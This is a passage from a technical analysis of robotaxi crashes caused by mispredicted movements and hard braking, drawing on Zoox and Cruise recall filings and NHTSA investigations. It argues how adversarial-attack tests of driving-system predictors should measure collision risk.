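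A crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025 also involved a predicted movement that didn't happen. A passenger car was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, which Amazon owns. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep coming, so it slowed and steered right. The car stopped instead. The robotaxi braked hard but couldn't avoid contact, according to the company statement in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. Nobody was hurt. The robotaxi was presumably steering to pass behind the car, through space that the forecast showed as empty.

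Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) gives an "inaccurately confident prediction" as the cause. That wording suggests the predictor assigned a low probability to the car stopping, although the report contains no probabilities. A contingency planner could have prepared for a stop only if the predictor had included one in its predictions.

Zoox found in simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. Braking distance is one likely reason for this threshold, since a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 20 m to stop from 40 mph but 11 m from 30 mph. Two days after the crash, Zoox resumed driverless service on slower roads, and by 17 April it had updated the software on all its vehicles on public roads.

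### Hard braking and rear-end crashes

NHTSA's investigation of Cruise allows a rough estimate, for one fleet, of how often a hard brake ends in a crash. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, counts 7,632 hard-braking events commanded by Cruise's driving system. NHTSA found that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, so the ratio is

$$\frac{10}{7632}\approx 0.13\%,$$

or one crash for every 763 hard brakes. With so few crashes, the 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 0.24%. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a term for people such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. That is one injury crash for every 1,908 hard brakes.

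Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists misprediction as only one of three possible causes of unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approaches from behind. The three are a wrong forecast of the close follower's path, poorer sensor precision at short range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related, but didn't divide them among the three causes. It also disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do and that updates to perception, prediction and planning had reduced the problem further.

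Zoox had two similar crashes within a week in April 2024, both in test vehicles with a safety driver. In Las Vegas, the vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic approached quickly from behind and crossed from the left of the lane to the right. In its chronology of the crashes, Zoox reports that the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked, and the motorcyclist then hit the vehicle. Both riders had minor injuries, according to the NHTSA *ODI Resume* (2024) that opened the Zoox investigation.

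The San Francisco crash is unusual because braking for a predicted collision helped cause a real one. The attack studies tested false threats from cars that were alongside, ahead or parked, and did not treat the driver behind as a possible cause of the braking. In this crash, and possibly in some of Cruise's crashes, the software braked because of the road user behind.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the Zoox case, lists four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. It doesn't give the number of hard-braking events, so we can't calculate a ratio to compare with Cruise's. Zoox maintained that neither problem was a safety defect and reported no recurrence after 28 April 2024. It finished updating its fleet in November 2024.

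NHTSA also reviewed cases in which Cruise vehicles stopped and stayed in place. It found that none led to a crash or injury, but that the risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stops and how visible it is. These cases support recording needless stops separately from hard braking.

### Why one in 763 isn't the risk per attack

An attack can lead to a crash with or without a hard brake by the ego vehicle. Written out, the risk is

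$$P(\text{crash}\mid\text{attack})=P(\text{brake}\mid\text{attack})\,P(\text{crash}\mid\text{brake, attack})+P(\text{crash, no brake}\mid\text{attack}),$$

where "brake" means a hard brake. The Cruise ratio doesn't supply any of these three terms.

Recorded road incidents give no information about the first term, the chance that an attack makes the car brake hard, because no attack took place in them. The last term covers missed threats in which the car never brakes hard before impact, so a count that starts from hard brakes leaves those crashes out.

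The ratio looks most like the middle term, but it covers different events. NHTSA counted every hard brake above certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Some of the 7,632 events may have prevented a crash, such as a stop for a pedestrian who had actually stepped out. Many others probably happened with no vehicle close behind. If only 5% of the events had a close follower, and all 10 crashes came from that group, its ratio would be 10 in 382, or 2.6%, which is twenty times the overall figure. For an attacker who waited for a close follower, the chance of causing a crash would be closer to this higher ratio.

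The comparison could also overstate the danger. Zhang and colleagues' fake lane change misled only three forecasts in a row, and a car might respond by braking more briefly or gently than in the incidents Cruise's system recorded. NHTSA's summary doesn't include the deceleration threshold, so a tester can't check whether a simulated brake would have counted as an incident.

For the same reasons, multiplying the ratio by a rate from a simulation gives a meaningless number. For example, the attack through shared sensor data caused needless braking in 75% of clear-road scenarios, and 75% of 0.13% is about 0.1%. That figure would combine results from a dozen scenarios chosen to have no traffic in the way with data on thousands of hard brakes that another company's cars made for many different reasons.

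### How recorded harm differs from simulated harm

| | Attack tests | Road incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong forecast | Small changes to a path, or false sensor data | Unusual vehicles, sudden changes of course, close followers |
| Speed | 5 to 10 km/h in the test-car drives | Above 64 km/h for the Zoox fault in Las Vegas; low relative speed in Waymo's two contacts |
| Traffic behind | Recorded or simulated cars | Motorcyclists in both of the Zoox braking crashes from April 2024 |
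| Severity | Usually a count of contacts or predicted contacts | From no injuries to two people injured in one crash |

The road incidents show that the rest of a deployed driving system can fail to correct a wrong forecast before it leads to a collision. They give little support to the claim that an attacker can cause such a forecast by shifting a car's path by less than a metre, because a bus with a hidden front section and a pickup towed backwards are both far from normal traffic. The car in the Las Vegas driveway comes closest to an attack that uses ordinary movement, since it only crept forward and stopped.

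The two crashes after a false forecast also suggest that attack tests should record whether the ego vehicle collides with the car whose movement it mispredicted. In both crashes, the ego vehicle responded to a movement that didn't happen, and its response put it where the other car actually was. A test that measures only peak braking and following traffic would miss such a collision, and nuPlan's at-fault collision rate could miss it too. That rate wouldn't have counted the Cruise crash, which injured two people, if the Cruise vehicle had come to a complete stop before the impact.

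The physical evidence on attacks is limited because it comes from low speeds. The test car that drove past the parked Tesla never exceeded about 10 km/h, and a car braking at 8 m/s² from that speed stops in half a metre. From 40 mph, it would need about forty times that distance. A fault like the one Zoox found would not appear in a trial at walking or jogging pace, and a plan to brake that looks alarming at that pace may be harmless. Neither Cruise nor Zoox gives the deceleration in any of these crashes, so the filings can't be used to determine whether the simulated decelerations are realistic.

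Simulations can overstate or understate the harm that braking causes to traffic behind. Replayed traffic can exaggerate rear-end crashes because it doesn't react to the braking car. On the road, more than 99.8% of Cruise's hard brakes led to no reported crash. nuPlan's cars do react, but they follow the centre of their lane, so none behaves like a motorcyclist riding between lanes, and the people hurt in the Zoox braking crashes were on motorcycles. Tests for rear-end harm therefore need following traffic that can react, including some motorcycles that approach quickly or change position within the lane.

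Severity is harder to compare because attack tests usually just count collisions. Each of Waymo's two contacts would count the same as Cruise's left-turn crash, although only the left-turn crash hurt anyone. Recording the relative speed at contact would distinguish them with almost no extra work.

Recorded incidents provide little further evidence about merges. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, another robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes, some of them during lane changes into other vehicles. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) doesn't name misprediction as a cause, so these crashes can't be counted with the ones above. Other recalls in 2026 had different causes. Waymo's November recall concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall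 Report* (2026) describes a failure to detect heavy smoke.

The companies' fixes were also narrower than a defence against attacks would need to be. Each followed a known crash, and Cruise and Zoox each judged that their update had dealt with the condition behind it, but an attacker would search for a different condition. Testers can still use the old crashes to check a simulator. They can rebuild the left turn, the bus or the driveway, give the planner the wrong forecast described in the filing, and vary the speeds and gaps that the filing omits. If no plausible combination produces a collision, the simulator probably produces too few collisions to show that an attack is harmless.
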